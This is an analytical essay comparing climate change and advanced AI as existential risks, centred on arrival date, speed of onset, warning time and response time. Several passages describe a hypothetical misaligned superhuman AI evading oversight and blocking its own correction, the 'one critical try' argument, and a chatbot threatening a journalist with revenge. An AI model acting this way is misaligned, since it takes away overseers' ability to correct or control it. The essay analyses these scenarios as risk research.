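# Speed of onset and time to respond in comparing climate and AI catastrophe

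## The two risks, the published estimates and four meanings of speed

Climate change is the warming of the Earth by carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, which come mostly from burning fossil fuels. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means machines that equal or surpass people at most intellectual work. Researchers who study threats to human survival usually rank AI as a much greater risk than climate change, partly, they say, because it could leave less time to respond. Severe warming unfolds over decades to centuries, so a society that underestimates it in one decade can correct itself in the next. In some AI scenarios, disaster follows the first warning within months or a few years, which may leave at most one chance to correct course.

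The two dangers also work by different routes. Warming could kill through heat, failed harvests and flooding, and it could make wars and other dangers worse. *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of the academic literature, describes loss of control as the AI route most directly linked to extinction. In this scenario, people would build a system with superhuman planning ability and fail to make its goals match their own. The system would then work around human oversight and might, for example, alter the Earth's environment on a large scale without regard to whether anyone survives. According to the review, many research leaders think this is highly unlikely.

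### What counts as the catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that a given cause kills all humans within a stated period. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers is an existential catastrophe even if millions of people survive.

The climate estimate can change a lot depending on whether it covers only extinction or any existential catastrophe. In the hottest case in *Climate change*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, humanity burns far more fossil fuel than it is now on course to, the clouds that shade the oceans break up, and the world warms by about 13°C. Outdoor work becomes impossible for most of the year in the tropics, but much of the land stays habitable, so the chance of this scenario causing extinction is close to zero. The chance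 of it causing an existential catastrophe is harder to estimate, because it depends on whether survivors of some later collapse could rebuild with the most accessible fuel already burned. *Climate change* acknowledges that rebuilding might be harder. The AI estimate also grows under the wider term, which would include a world where machines keep people alive but hold power permanently. The definitions alone don't determine which estimate grows more.

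Writers in the field do not use "extinction" and "existential catastrophe" consistently. ÓhÉigeartaigh says he may use them interchangeably, and he reports the philosopher Toby Ord's well-known 1 in 10 estimate for AI as a likelihood of extinction, although Ord gave it as a likelihood of existential catastrophe. Some critics doubt that the wider term is usable at all. *Existential Change*, a book chapter, argues that humanity's "potential" is either a fuzzy idea or a stand-in for the writer's own vision of a high-tech future. It also objects to scholars who ask whether warming would make the Earth uninhabitable and present their answer as one about existential risk. This objection applies to several of the low climate figures below, which rest largely on how much habitable land would remain.

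### Four quantities under one word

"Speed" can refer to four different lengths of time, and an argument about one of them often passes for an argument about another.

*Arrival date* is when the dangerous process begins in earnest. For warming, that has already happened. For AI, the date is a forecast. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, collected predictions that gave even odds of human-level or transformative AI by dates between 2040 and 2066, and forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. McAleese treats the date as something people could change. He guesses that a superintelligent system built in 2022 would have carried a 50% risk of existential catastrophe, and that each year of delay, if researchers spent it on safety, would lower the risk by about one percentage point. He calls these numbers very uncertain, but they illustrate how a later arrival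 could lower the risk even if the process runs just as fast once it starts.

*Speed of onset* is how long the process takes from its recognisable start to its worst effects. If the West Antarctic Ice Sheet collapsed, the seas would rise by around 5 metres over 100 years, according to John Halstead's *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2023). The equivalent for AI is takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In a 2014 survey, which McAleese cites, experts gave a 10% chance that takeoff would take two years or less and a 75% chance that it would take thirty years or less.

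*Warning time* is the interval between a clear sign of danger and the point of no return, after which no available action prevents the outcome. It can be long even where onset is short. In some models, ocean clouds break up once carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 parts per million, adding 8°C within years to decades. The concentration was 415 when Halstead wrote, so if the models place the threshold correctly, the sudden event would follow a slow and measurable approach. 80,000 Hours notes that many scientists find the best-known model too simple to be plausible. AI has no comparable measure of approaching danger. In 2023 a Microsoft chatbot threatened a journalist with revenge over a negative story, as Toby Ord recounts in his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*. Microsoft subdued the behaviour. Ord thinks the system was simulating a character and did not really seek vengeance, so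 it is debatable whether this was a clear sign of danger, and nobody can say how far it was from a point of no return.

*Response time* is how long societies need to recognise a danger, agree on what to do and do it. Recognition alone can be slow. The likely range for climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide, hardly changed from 1.5°C to 4.5°C in forty years of research. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on climate, then narrowed it to 2.5°C to 4°C in its latest assessment. Governments moved faster on AI, at least at first. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and little more than a year later 28 countries and the European Union had signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Ord calls the shift amazing, but a declaration is a step in reaching agreement,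 and most of the action comes afterwards.

A danger can be fast in one of these senses and slow in another. The break-up of the clouds would come late, if at all, but would then unfold fast. Sea level rise has already begun but is slow. Halstead expects about 75 centimetres this century on current policy and 10 metres over ten thousand years. Similarly, human-level AI systems might appear next year and take three decades to pull far ahead of people, or they might appear in 2066 and do it in eighteen months. A belief that powerful AI is close or distant therefore doesn't establish how quickly it will move or whether there will be time to react.

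The comparison that matters for survival is between warning time and response time. If a society needs thirty years to act and the point of no return is twenty years away, it is already too late, even if the harm then unfolds slowly.

### The published estimates

The best-known pair of figures comes from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), which surveys existential risks. 80,000 Hours and Halstead give lower climate estimates. Surveys of researchers also provide estimates for AI. The table lists each figure with its outcome and time span.

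| Source | Outcome and time span | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord (figures from 2020) | Existential catastrophe, next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 80,000 Hours, direct | Extinction, no span given | Under 1 in 1,000,000 | No figure |
| 80,000 Hours, through other dangers | Extinction, no span given | About 1 in 10,000 | No figure |
| Halstead, direct | Extinction, over all time | Hard to get above 1 in 100,000 | No figure |
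| Halstead, through other dangers | Existential catastrophe, no span given | About 1 in 100,000; hard to get above 1 in 1,000 | No figure |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2017, in Halstead | Extinction before the end of the century | No figure | About 4% (implied by median answers) |
| Survey of 2,778 AI authors, 2024, in ÓhÉigeartaigh | Extinction or an equally bad outcome, no span given | No figure | 37.8% to 51.4% of respondents said at least 10% |

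Only Ord's two estimates share an author, a definition and a time span, so only they can be compared without adjustment. His estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for climate. In the 2024 talk, Ord declined to give new figures but said that the climate risk had gone down, that the news on AI was mixed, and that none of his estimates had moved far. The talk predates most of the AI systems now in use. Ord meant the original figures to be right only to an order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* repeats this caveat and warns that readers may anchor on the numbers anyway. The philosopher David Thorstad, whom ÓhÉigeartaigh cites, has argued that the climate figure is too high.

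The 2022 version of 80,000 Hours' climate profile put the direct risk at about 1 in 10,000 and the indirect contribution at 1 in 1,000 at most. The current version lowers the first estimate by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10. The indirect figure rests on a guess that climate's contribution to other risks is "at most a few orders of magnitude higher" than its direct risk. This reasoning is weak because the direct risk doesn't limit the indirect one, since a danger that couldn't kill everyone by itself could still do a lot to bring on a war that might.

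A better method is to start from the other danger and estimate how much of it is due to climate change. Hilton, who wrote the profile, tried this in an online discussion. If warming accounts for 1% of the chance of nuclear war, the indirect risk by that route is below 1 in 100,000. (Ord's estimate for nuclear war is 1 in 1,000, and 1% of that is 1 in 100,000.) Hilton found the result a bit small but consistent with his own estimate of 1 in 10,000. If a tenfold difference counts as consistent, these estimates are too rough for the gap between them to be reliable.

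Halstead's direct estimate covers all future time, while Ord's covers a century. The risk over a century cannot exceed the risk over all time, so converting Halstead's estimate to a century would leave it unchanged or lower it further. The two estimates differ partly because Ord's definition counts unrecovered collapse, and partly because Halstead and Ord disagree about how bad warming can get.

The size of the gap also depends on which of Halstead's estimates are compared. His 4% risk for AI is 4,000 times his estimate of 1 in 100,000 for direct extinction from climate change. He struggles to get the indirect climate risk above 1 in 1,000, and against that figure the ratio is 40. Neither ratio is strictly valid, because the outcomes and time spans differ, but people often make comparisons like these.

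The surveys have a different weakness. Their respondents estimated the risk from AI, so there is no climate estimate from the same people. The question in the 2024 survey also covered extinction or something equally bad, which is closer to existential catastrophe than to extinction. Its respondents had published on AI, so they were experts in building the technology but not necessarily in forecasting human extinction. McAleese reports two older surveys about what would happen if human-level machine intelligence existed. The average estimate in one was an 18% chance of existential catastrophe, and the median in the other was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad outcome". Because these figures are conditional on the technology existing, turning one into a risk for this century means multiplying it by the chance that the technology arrives in time. The result therefore depends on the expected arrival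 date.

In a 2008 survey, specialists in global catastrophic risk estimated a 19% overall chance of human extinction before 2100, most of it from emerging or future technology. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites no such survey for climate alone and relies instead on the judgement of individual scholars. Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill think the direct risk of extinction from climate change is very low, while Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst outcomes "dangerously unexplored". Comparisons of the two risks therefore tend to set a few people's models of the climate against a poll of people who work on AI.

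### How much of the gap is speed

All the estimates put the risk from AI well above the risk from climate change, and the climate estimates clearly reflect how slowly warming happens. 80,000 Hours argues that gradual problems are generally easier to cope with. Seas will rise over centuries, it says, which makes flood defences easier to build, and methane frozen under the ocean floor would escape over centuries or millennia, which leaves more time to adapt. It also argues that even at 13°C of warming, and even if people did nothing to adapt, enough land would stay cool enough to live on. If that is right, warming would not cause extinction at any speed.

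The AI figures also contain assumptions about response. McAleese points out that Ord's 1 in 10 assumes humanity makes a serious effort to reduce the danger, and thinks the number would be far higher without that effort. The climate figures account for some response too. 80,000 Hours and Halstead both consider a world that burns all its recoverable fossil fuel but think it very unlikely, in Halstead's case partly because clean technology has advanced and already has substantial government support. Lowering the climate estimates because climate change is slow, or raising the AI estimates because AI is fast, therefore risks counting the same consideration twice.

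So the factor of 100 between Ord's estimates, like the factor of 40 or 4,000 between Halstead's, reflects at least two things: how much harm each danger could do if nobody responded, and how likely people are to respond in time. Speed mainly affects the second. The question is how much of the gap speed explains, and whether the evidence on warming, AI and the record of human institutions justifies that part of the gap.

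## The view that slow warming and fast AI put the two risks far apart

Many people who rank AI far above climate change think that speed explains much of the difference. Assembled from several authors, their argument has five premises:

1. Warming can cause extinction only if it outruns adaptation by every human population, everywhere.
2. Warming takes decades to centuries to do its worst.
3. In that time people can move, change their crops, cut emissions and invent new technology.
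4. AI could pass from manageable to uncontrollable before institutions react.
5. A serious mistake with an AI system stronger than its makers may leave nobody able to try again.

On this view, AI is much more likely than climate change to kill everyone. The argument would hold even if climate change killed hundreds of millions of people, as long as some people somewhere adapted fast enough to survive.

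### Outrunning every population on Earth

Humanity would not go extinct if ten thousand people survived in a few scattered refuges, and their descendants might recover even after a thousand bad years. People already live in deserts, on high plateaus and inside the Arctic Circle. To cause extinction, warming would have to ruin the last habitable place before anyone there found a way to live with it. Even a grim forecast for the average person doesn't settle whether that could happen.

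Halstead argues in detail that people would keep up with the warming. He expects 4°C of warming to harm food production, but he thinks the average person will still eat more than today because farming technology keeps improving. He also expects average incomes to grow by several hundred per cent this century despite the warming, which would help pay for irrigation and flood defences. A blogger's digest, *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*, adds that calories per person have risen by 20% to 50% in almost all regions since 1961. According to the digest, Halstead doesn't think even 9.5°C of warming would destroy world agriculture, and he gives a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding that much warming if people burn all the recoverable fossil fuel.

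These are averages, and Halstead expects the losses to fall mostly on poor countries near the equator, some of which may end up worse off than they are now. That is a grave injustice, but it doesn't make extinction much more likely. A more serious weakness is that the forecasts assume decades of further progress. A nuclear war or a pandemic could end that progress, and Halstead acknowledges that the survivors would have to rebuild in a less hospitable climate.

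Time also lets people reduce the warming itself, and the progress so far is some of the best evidence for this view. Halstead reports that current policy once seemed likely to lead to 4°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. The most likely figure is now about 2.7°C, and the chance of 6°C has fallen from more than 10% to well below 1%. In the meantime, the cost of solar power fell by 15% a year between 2010 and 2020, while none of nearly 3,000 climate-economy models projected a fall of more than 6% a year. Over the decade, the cost fell by about 80%, whereas the most optimistic model projected a fall of less than half.

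Not all of this improvement came from societies correcting course. Expected warming fell partly because emissions now look likely to be lower, but also because scientists became more certain about how the climate responds to carbon dioxide. The second change is good news, but it isn't evidence of how well societies respond. Correction is also incomplete, because unless people remove the carbon dioxide they have emitted, its concentration will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to natural levels. A society that changes course in 2050 will still have to live with what it emitted before then.

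Halstead's own case depends less on slow warming than the five premises suggest. His low estimate of the risk that warming directly causes extinction rests mostly on physical limits. He thinks the most plausible route is a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming feeds on itself until the planet is uninhabitable. In the models he cites, this requires at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and he doesn't think there is enough recoverable fossil fuel to reach that level. If he is right, people could not trigger a runaway greenhouse effect however quickly they burned the fuel.

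His other main reason does depend on speed, but in a way that weakens the argument. The Earth has been more than 17°C hotter several times without runaway feedbacks killing all life, but the warming in those periods was usually much slower. In the Palaeocene–Eocene Thermal Maximum, a hot period about 56 million years ago, temperatures rose by 5°C over 3,000 to 20,000 years. Current policies would produce about half that rise in roughly 250 years. Modern warming is slow in political terms but very fast in geological terms, so the blogger accepts in the digest that the past is an imperfect guide.

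Climate tipping points are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system keeps changing by itself. Holders of the view argue that these don't break the second premise, because most take decades to play out. Even termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if people suddenly stopped cooling the planet with reflective particles, would be severe only after a long period of such cooling. Stopping after two years would do little harm, but stopping after thirty could be devastating if emissions had kept rising and adaptation had been neglected.

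The remaining extinction risk is mostly the chance that scientists are wrong about some fast process. For example, frozen methane under the sea might escape over a few years. The evidence summarised in the blogger's digest is against this, because most of the methane would never reach the atmosphere and past warming released little of it. People who accept this reasoning still disagree about how much confidence it supports. Some doubt that anyone can be more than 99.9% sure that warming won't cause extinction, because that leaves very little room for errors in the models. Others think the danger is temporary, because within about a century technology may let people survive without depending on the climate.

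The low climate estimates from Ord, Halstead and MacAskill are also not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each had started from scratch. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (2022), an essay critical of the philosophy that gives priority to the far future, notes that Ord based his figure partly on unpublished research by Halstead. Halstead later wrote his report as part of the research for MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*.

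### From manageable to uncontrollable

In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), Roman Yampolskiy uses temperature to illustrate how fast AI could develop. He compares climate change, in which temperatures rise by a few degrees over 100 years, to a soft (slow) takeoff. The climate equivalent of a hard (fast) takeoff, he writes, would be a rise of 100 degrees in a week.

This comparison changes both the speed and the size of the warming. If "a few degrees" means three, the second kind of warming is about 170,000 times as fast and more than thirty times as large. A rise of 100 degrees would almost certainly kill everyone even if it took a century. The comparison conveys what it would be like to have no time to react, but it can't show how much of the danger from AI comes from speed and how much from the size of the harm.

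Yampolskiy calls a hard takeoff likely but also says that nobody knows the actual speed. He answers people who expect a soft takeoff and years to prepare by saying that it is wise to be ready for the worst case. This is a good reason to prepare, but it doesn't show that the worst case is probable, and ranking risks requires probabilities. Someone who gave a hard takeoff a 1% chance could take his advice and still reject the ranking.

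He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on a hard takeoff. Replying to people who think superintelligence is too far off to worry about, he points out that the methods for making it safe may take even longer to develop. If so, the methods would come too late even in a slow takeoff.

*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that AI progress doesn't stop at human level, so systems with human-level generality are likely to lead quickly to systems that far surpass people in science, economics and war. If so, people may have little time between the last system they can manage and the first they can't, and institutions that wait for proof of danger would get it too late. Judging whether the transition would be that quick requires models of takeoff and evidence about how fast AI can improve AI research.

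Some people who have worked in AI think very little time remains. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, expects full superintelligence in roughly two to three years and thinks governments should ideally have begun to slow the AI race already.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who developed the neural networks behind modern AI, said in May 2023 that AI "might end up being more urgent" than climate change, as Fortune (2023) reported. His reason was that the remedy for climate change is obvious ("just stop burning carbon"), whereas with AI "it's not at all clear what you should do." A society that doesn't know the remedy will need years to work one out before it can respond, even if everyone agrees that the danger is real.

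Hinton's contrast is less sharp than it seems, because AI has an equally blunt remedy, which is to stop building more powerful systems. Nobody knows how to build them safely. Fossil fuels posed a partly similar problem, since it was always easy to say "just stop", but progress came when people found other ways to get energy. Stopping might even be easier for AI. Irving thinks an agreement among fewer than ten people, mainly the heads of AI companies and a few national leaders, could be enough to slow development, although he adds that none of the company heads wants to act alone. If he is right about the number, the response to AI could be much faster than the response to climate change, which involves almost everyone who uses energy.

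Three years later, Chico Harlan drew the same contrast between a known remedy and an unknown one in the New York Times article *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026). He describes climate science as settled and the means of cutting emissions as proven and plentiful, but says solutions to a loss of control over AI don't yet exist. He also quotes Ord, who considers AI the greater risk among the things that could end humanity. The quote confirms Ord's ranking but doesn't mention speed, so it can't show how much the ranking depends on speed.

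Harlan includes two climate scholars who dispute the contrast. Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, objects that climate change is already killing people while the threat from AI is hypothetical. She is right about the present harm, but a danger can be certain and deadly without being able to kill everyone. Katherine Richardson, who studies the limits of the Earth system, makes a deeper objection. She says that most human progress took place within a narrow range of temperatures and that nobody knows whether people could thrive in a world 2°C or 3°C warmer. She warns that people could lose control of the process, as many AI researchers fear with AI. Her objection challenges the assumption that a slow process must be manageable, though it doesn't show that warming is fast.

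### One critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known proponent of the claim that people will not get a second attempt at controlling advanced AI. Engineers normally learn from failure, as when investigators find out why a bridge fell down so that the next one stands. Yudkowsky argues that this method stops working once an AI system is more capable than the people in charge of it.

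While a system is too weak to defeat its overseers, they can test it, find its faults and retrain it. At some point they have to run a system that is strong enough to defeat them. The good behaviour of weaker systems doesn't guarantee that this one will behave well, because it has options they never had. If its goals are wrong, it can prevent anyone from correcting them, and nobody survives to apply the lesson. Its makers therefore have to get it right the first time, however many weaker systems they have tested. According to an opinion piece in The Spectator Australia, after such a disaster there would be "no chance for inquiries, apologies, or promises to do better next time."

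This is an argument about irreversibility, and it would apply to a slow takeoff too. Even if AI improved gradually over thirty years, there would still be a first system capable of overpowering its makers. A faster takeoff gives them less practice beforehand. If developers finish an improved system every six months, they can study twenty systems on the way from human level to overwhelming superiority if the passage takes ten years, but only one if it takes six months.

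The value of this practice depends on whether lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If they don't, twenty rounds are hardly better than one, and slowing AI down would help only by giving researchers time to find a different approach. If they do, a slow takeoff would make the critical try much safer. Someone who believes the lessons carry over therefore has reason to put great weight on speed, and someone who shares Yudkowsky's pessimism has less reason to.

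Climate change has no obvious equivalent of the critical try. Each year's emissions add a little to the warming, and a decade of bad policy makes the problem worse, but policy can still improve afterward. Tipping points are a partial exception, since passing one may be irreversible. But people could still respond to the damage and avoid the next one, which they couldn't do if a hostile superintelligence had taken control.

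### Arriving sooner and moving faster

Some comparisons of climate and AI risks are mainly about when each will begin. *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint addressed to climate researchers, suggests that technological risks from AI may "materialize more rapidly than many climate impacts." That could mean they will start sooner or unfold faster once they start. The preprint's practical questions are mostly about the first possibility. It sketches three scenarios for AI development and asks whether climate researchers should give more weight to near-term work, change how they train graduate students and cooperate with people who work on AI safety, but it doesn't recommend any single response.

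Based on the forecast dates, the case that AI will arrive first looks reasonably strong. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across all kinds of tasks, has stood at 2033, with a quarter of the probability before 2028 and a quarter after 2045. The definition was demanding, requiring the system, among other things, to convince a judge during a two-hour interrogation that it was human and to assemble a model car with robotic limbs. The earliest published dates for a collapse of the Atlantic current system that carries tropical warmth to Europe run from about 2037 to 2055, and that range is highly speculative.

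Even the earliest climate dates fall after the median forecast for AGI. The order is still uncertain, because the range of dates for the collapse of the Atlantic current overlaps with the later part of the AGI forecast. A catastrophe could also come later than either date, since Europe would cool over a decade or more after the current failed, and AGI could exist for years before it endangered anyone, if it ever did.

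AGI's arrival date is separate from its speed of onset, but an early arrival creates a problem for the climate half of the argument. If AGI comes in the 2030s, most of the century in which people are supposed to adapt to warming will come after it. AGI might speed up the development of clean technology, or it might cause so much economic growth that emissions rise. Either way, forecasts of slow adaptation that leave out AI would be based on conditions that are unlikely to occur.

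### What else the view needs

Even if all five premises are true, they support the ranking only with some further assumptions:

1. Warming threatens human survival mainly through its direct effects. If warming helped to cause a nuclear war, the war could unfold in days, however slowly the planet had warmed.
2. People use the time that slow warming gives them, and don't treat its slowness as a reason to wait.
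3. The chances to correct course come before the point of no return. Harm that takes centuries to arrive can become unavoidable much earlier.
4. AI gives few clear warnings while people can still act on them, or the warnings teach little about the systems that matter.
5. No small group of companies and governments could halt AI development quickly once the danger became clear.
6. An AI system that escaped human control would go on to kill everyone. A fast loss of control is a reason to expect a late response, but it doesn't by itself make the outcome extinction.

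## The view that slow onset encourages delay

The case for ranking AI far above climate change depends on people using the time that slow warming gives them. Critics doubt that they will, and think slowness is part of what makes climate change dangerous. If a threat does little harm in a given year, people have little reason to act that year, and the same may be true the next. A society could therefore have chances to correct course for decades and miss nearly all of them.

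### Why each generation passes the cost on

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner gave the best-known version of this argument in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, a 2006 article that he later expanded into a book. People who burn fossil fuels benefit immediately, but much of the harm comes after they have died, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for a long time, and the oceans and ice sheets respond slowly. Many of the people who would gain most from lower emissions aren't alive yet, so they can't vote, bargain or offer to share the cost.

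Gardiner starts with an idealised case in which generations don't overlap. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation gains 10 units of wealth by burning fuel freely and leaves 30 units of damage to the next. If they all burn freely, the first generation ends up 10 units ahead and every later one ends up 20 behind. If they all hold back, everyone ends up at zero, which every generation except the first would prefer. But no generation can change what its ancestors did, and whatever damage it inherits, it will be 10 units better off if it burns freely.

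This is worse than an ordinary problem of shared resources. Herders who overgraze a common pasture can meet, agree on limits and punish anyone who cheats, but later generations can't punish or reward people who have already died. Later generations may also find it harder to break the pattern. Gardiner points out that people who inherit severe damage might need to burn more fuel to protect themselves, and might even be justified in doing so.

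If slow onset encourages delay, having many chances to correct course is less reassuring than it seems. A government that reviews its climate policy every five years has twenty chances in a century, but if every review fails for the same reason, twenty are little better than one.

Real generations overlap, which weakens the argument. A thirty-year-old voter in 2026 may well be alive in 2080, and many older voters care about their grandchildren. It is also doubtful that restraint only burdens the people who practise it. In his 2023 chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction*, the Cambridge risk researcher Luke Kemp includes cleaner air for people alive now among the benefits of cutting emissions. He cites an estimate that fine particles from burning fossil fuels caused about 10.2 million excess deaths in 2012. When economists count such benefits, he argues, many cuts pay for themselves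 regardless of how much warming they prevent.

But if cutting emissions brings benefits now, selfish generations should already have done it. Kemp blames the delay mainly on the fossil fuel industry and the wealthy people who profit from it. He writes that companies paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science, and that long-lived power stations and other equipment locked economies into using more fuel. On this account, slow onset isn't the main cause of delay, but it probably helped the campaigns, because it is easier to cast doubt on a harm that hasn't arrived.

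Kemp thinks powerful producers obstruct the response to every catastrophic danger that people create. If he is right, AI companies could also delay the response to AI, and there would be less time to overcome that delay than there is with climate change.

### The bathtub

People might also delay because they misunderstand how warming works. Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock, an amount that builds up over time, and emissions are the flow into it. The stock grows whenever more carbon dioxide enters the atmosphere than leaves it, even if emissions are falling.

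A bathtub works the same way. Suppose the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes 5, so the water rises by 5 litres a minute. If someone turns the tap down to 7, the water still rises by 2 litres a minute. It stops rising only when the tap runs no faster than the drain. In the atmosphere, the drain is the net removal of carbon dioxide by oceans and plants.

Now suppose the tap is stiff and takes five minutes to turn down steadily from 10 litres a minute to 5. The tub gains another 12.5 litres in that time, so it will overflow unless someone starts turning the tap by the time it holds 87.5 litres. Anyone who waits until it holds 90 litres will flood the room, even though no water has spilled when they start.

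John Sterman, who studies complex systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the educator Linda Booth Sweeney tested whether people understand this in experiments with 212 MIT graduate students, reported in *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007). The students read a short, non-technical account of climate change and saw a scenario for the concentration of carbon dioxide. In one version, the concentration rose from about 370 parts per million in 2000 to 400 and levelled off by 2100. The students then sketched the future emissions and net removal that would produce this result.

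They didn't need calculus or any knowledge of climate science. If the concentration is steady, as much must be leaving the atmosphere as entering it, so the two lines have to meet. Emissions at the time were about twice net removal, so they had to fall far unless removal rose greatly.

In a 2008 summary of the results in *Science*, Sterman reported that 84% of the students drew lines that violated the principles of accumulation. Nearly two-thirds thought the concentration could stay steady while emissions exceeded removal, which violates conservation of mass because the extra carbon dioxide would have to vanish. About three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A typical mistake was to draw emissions with the same shape as the concentration, so that both rose and then levelled off.

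Anyone who thinks the concentration of greenhouse gases rises and falls with emissions will find "wait and see" sensible. If it did, a society could wait for serious harm, then cut its emissions and watch the problem shrink. Sterman and Booth Sweeney noted that most Americans in surveys considered climate change a serious risk but also thought large cuts could wait for more evidence of harm. These beliefs are compatible if the damage can be reversed quickly.

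The experiments show that well-educated people make this mistake, but not that it caused governments to delay. Ministers have scientific advisers who understand accumulation, and many governments delayed anyway. If misunderstanding is the main cause, though, the outlook is better than Gardiner's argument suggests, because teaching people how accumulation works is easier than giving future generations a vote.

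The bathtub example also shows a gap in the view that slowness is dangerous. If both the tap and the drain ran at half the speed and the tap still took five minutes to turn down, the tub would gain only 6.25 litres, and people could safely wait until it held almost 94. A slower danger is easier to avert if people take the same time to respond. Slowness makes things worse only if it leads people to delay by more than the extra time it gives them. Gardiner gives a reason why they might waste much of that time, but neither his argument nor the experiments show that they would delay by more than they gain.

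### Losing the ability to respond

Slowness could do more harm if societies became weaker while they waited. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 article by Kemp and co-authors in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, raised this possibility. It argued that warming could cause food and water shortages, loss of land and economic damage at the same time, and that these stresses could combine until whole systems failed together. Warming could also leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

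They also estimated that, in a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in extreme heat by 2070, in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C, compared with about 30 million today. Those places would include parts of two nuclear-armed states.

The argument implies that the time needed to respond can grow while the time available shrinks. Suppose a country needs 20 years to change its crops and build flood defences, and has 30 years before it is too late. If it wastes the decade it seems to have to spare, and failed harvests and debt meanwhile increase the time needed to 30 years, it will have only 20 years left to do the work.

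Kemp offers some historical evidence that a society's condition affects how well it withstands climate stress. The Maya city-state of Caracol came through one drought with few signs of breakdown, but a similar drought later coincided with a rapid and lasting crisis. The main difference seems to have been that the city was suffering from war and inequality by then. This is stronger evidence that divided societies cope badly with climate stress than that climate stress divides them, and the argument depends on both claims. Kemp reports that warming can trigger or worsen conflict where government is weak or ethnic groups are divided, but he says nobody knows how this relationship would change at higher temperatures.

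*Existential Change*, which Kemp wrote with SJ Beard, puts even more weight on social conditions. The chapter argues that 3°C of warming could be manageable in a world with high trust, wealth equality and close international cooperation, but catastrophic in a world of conflict and polarisation. If so, an estimate based only on temperature leaves out much of the danger, and it is harder to say how much of the danger is due to climate change, because a divided world would also be more vulnerable to a pandemic or to AI.

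Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied to *Climate Endgame* in the same journal with *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They agreed that researchers should study catastrophic risks but disputed that such scenarios were neglected. Many studies already relied on RCP8.5, a very high emissions scenario that the three considered implausible. They thought that giving such futures more attention could distort people's view of what was likely.

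Kemp and his co-authors answered that catastrophic climate risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study." His later chapter sets out evidence for the first two claims. More than 60% of the IPCC authors surveyed by the journal *Nature* expected at least 3°C of warming by the end of the century, but fewer than 10% of the mentions of temperature rise in IPCC reports concerned warming that high. Kemp accepts that cheap renewable energy has made RCP8.5 increasingly unlikely, but he argues that temperatures could still get very high with lower emissions if the climate is more sensitive than expected. On safety, *Existential Change* says studies comparing hopeful and fearful messages have mixed results, so there is little basis for assuming that research on the worst cases would make people give up.

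The two sides were partly measuring different things. Burgess and his co-authors looked at how often researchers use a high-emissions scenario, while Kemp looked at how often the IPCC discusses high temperatures. Researchers could use RCP8.5 to project wheat yields in 2050 without examining whether any government would collapse. Both sides could be right, because researchers may use extreme emissions scenarios too often and still study social breakdown too little.

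The reply's claim about plausible emissions matters most for the capacity to respond. If very high emissions are unlikely, the argument has to hold mostly at around 3°C of warming. Kemp thinks it could, and he says even 2°C could have catastrophic impacts under the right conditions. But neither side measured how quickly warming reduces a state's ability to act, so we can't tell from the exchange whether that ability would shrink faster than people could use it.

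### Harm that has already begun

In September 2026, the environmental policy scholar Leah Stokes objected that climate change is already killing people. According to Harlan, she wrote that AI was taking up all of people's attention and that many had conveniently forgotten how urgent climate change was. She cited that summer's deadly heatwaves in Europe and the collapse of a glacier in Nepal. Her argument is partly about delay, because a danger that has been around for decades can easily get less attention than one that seems new.

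The climate writer and campaigner Bill McKibben is less worried about that contest. In *Hold my (warm) beer* (2026), he predicts that the weather will keep forcing people to notice climate change. At the time, El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that raises temperatures worldwide, had matched its daily record from 2015 and was still growing. The glacier collapse had some of the effect he describes. Hertsgaard (2026) notes in *Is Nepal a Turning Point in Climate Coverage?* that even CBS News treated Nepal as a byword for environmental disaster, although its editor-in-chief had fired the network's entire climate unit.

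The disaster also showed that a slow process can kill suddenly, and that decades of warning about the climate were little use to people who needed a few minutes' warning of a flood. Part of a glacier more than a kilometre above the Trishuli valley fell on 26 August 2026, and the resulting flood killed over 1,400 people in Nepal and Tibet, according to Down To Earth's *The sky we stopped watching*. The water destroyed four monitoring stations. The last remaining gauge never reached its alarm threshold because it measured the river's height, not how fast it was rising.

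Deaths like these show that the harm is real and that existing defences are inadequate, but they are very little evidence about the risk of extinction. Breakthrough Journal's *About Last Summer* gives an early count of more than 30,000 excess deaths from the summer's heat in Europe. Adding the deaths from the flood brings the total to about 4 for every million people on Earth. Prengaman's *A climate novel imagined a heat wave killing 20 million people* (2026) reports on scientists who want the world to confront far worse cases, but even 20 million deaths would be about one person in 400. A rising death toll doesn't establish that any process could kill everyone, including people in cool, remote places.

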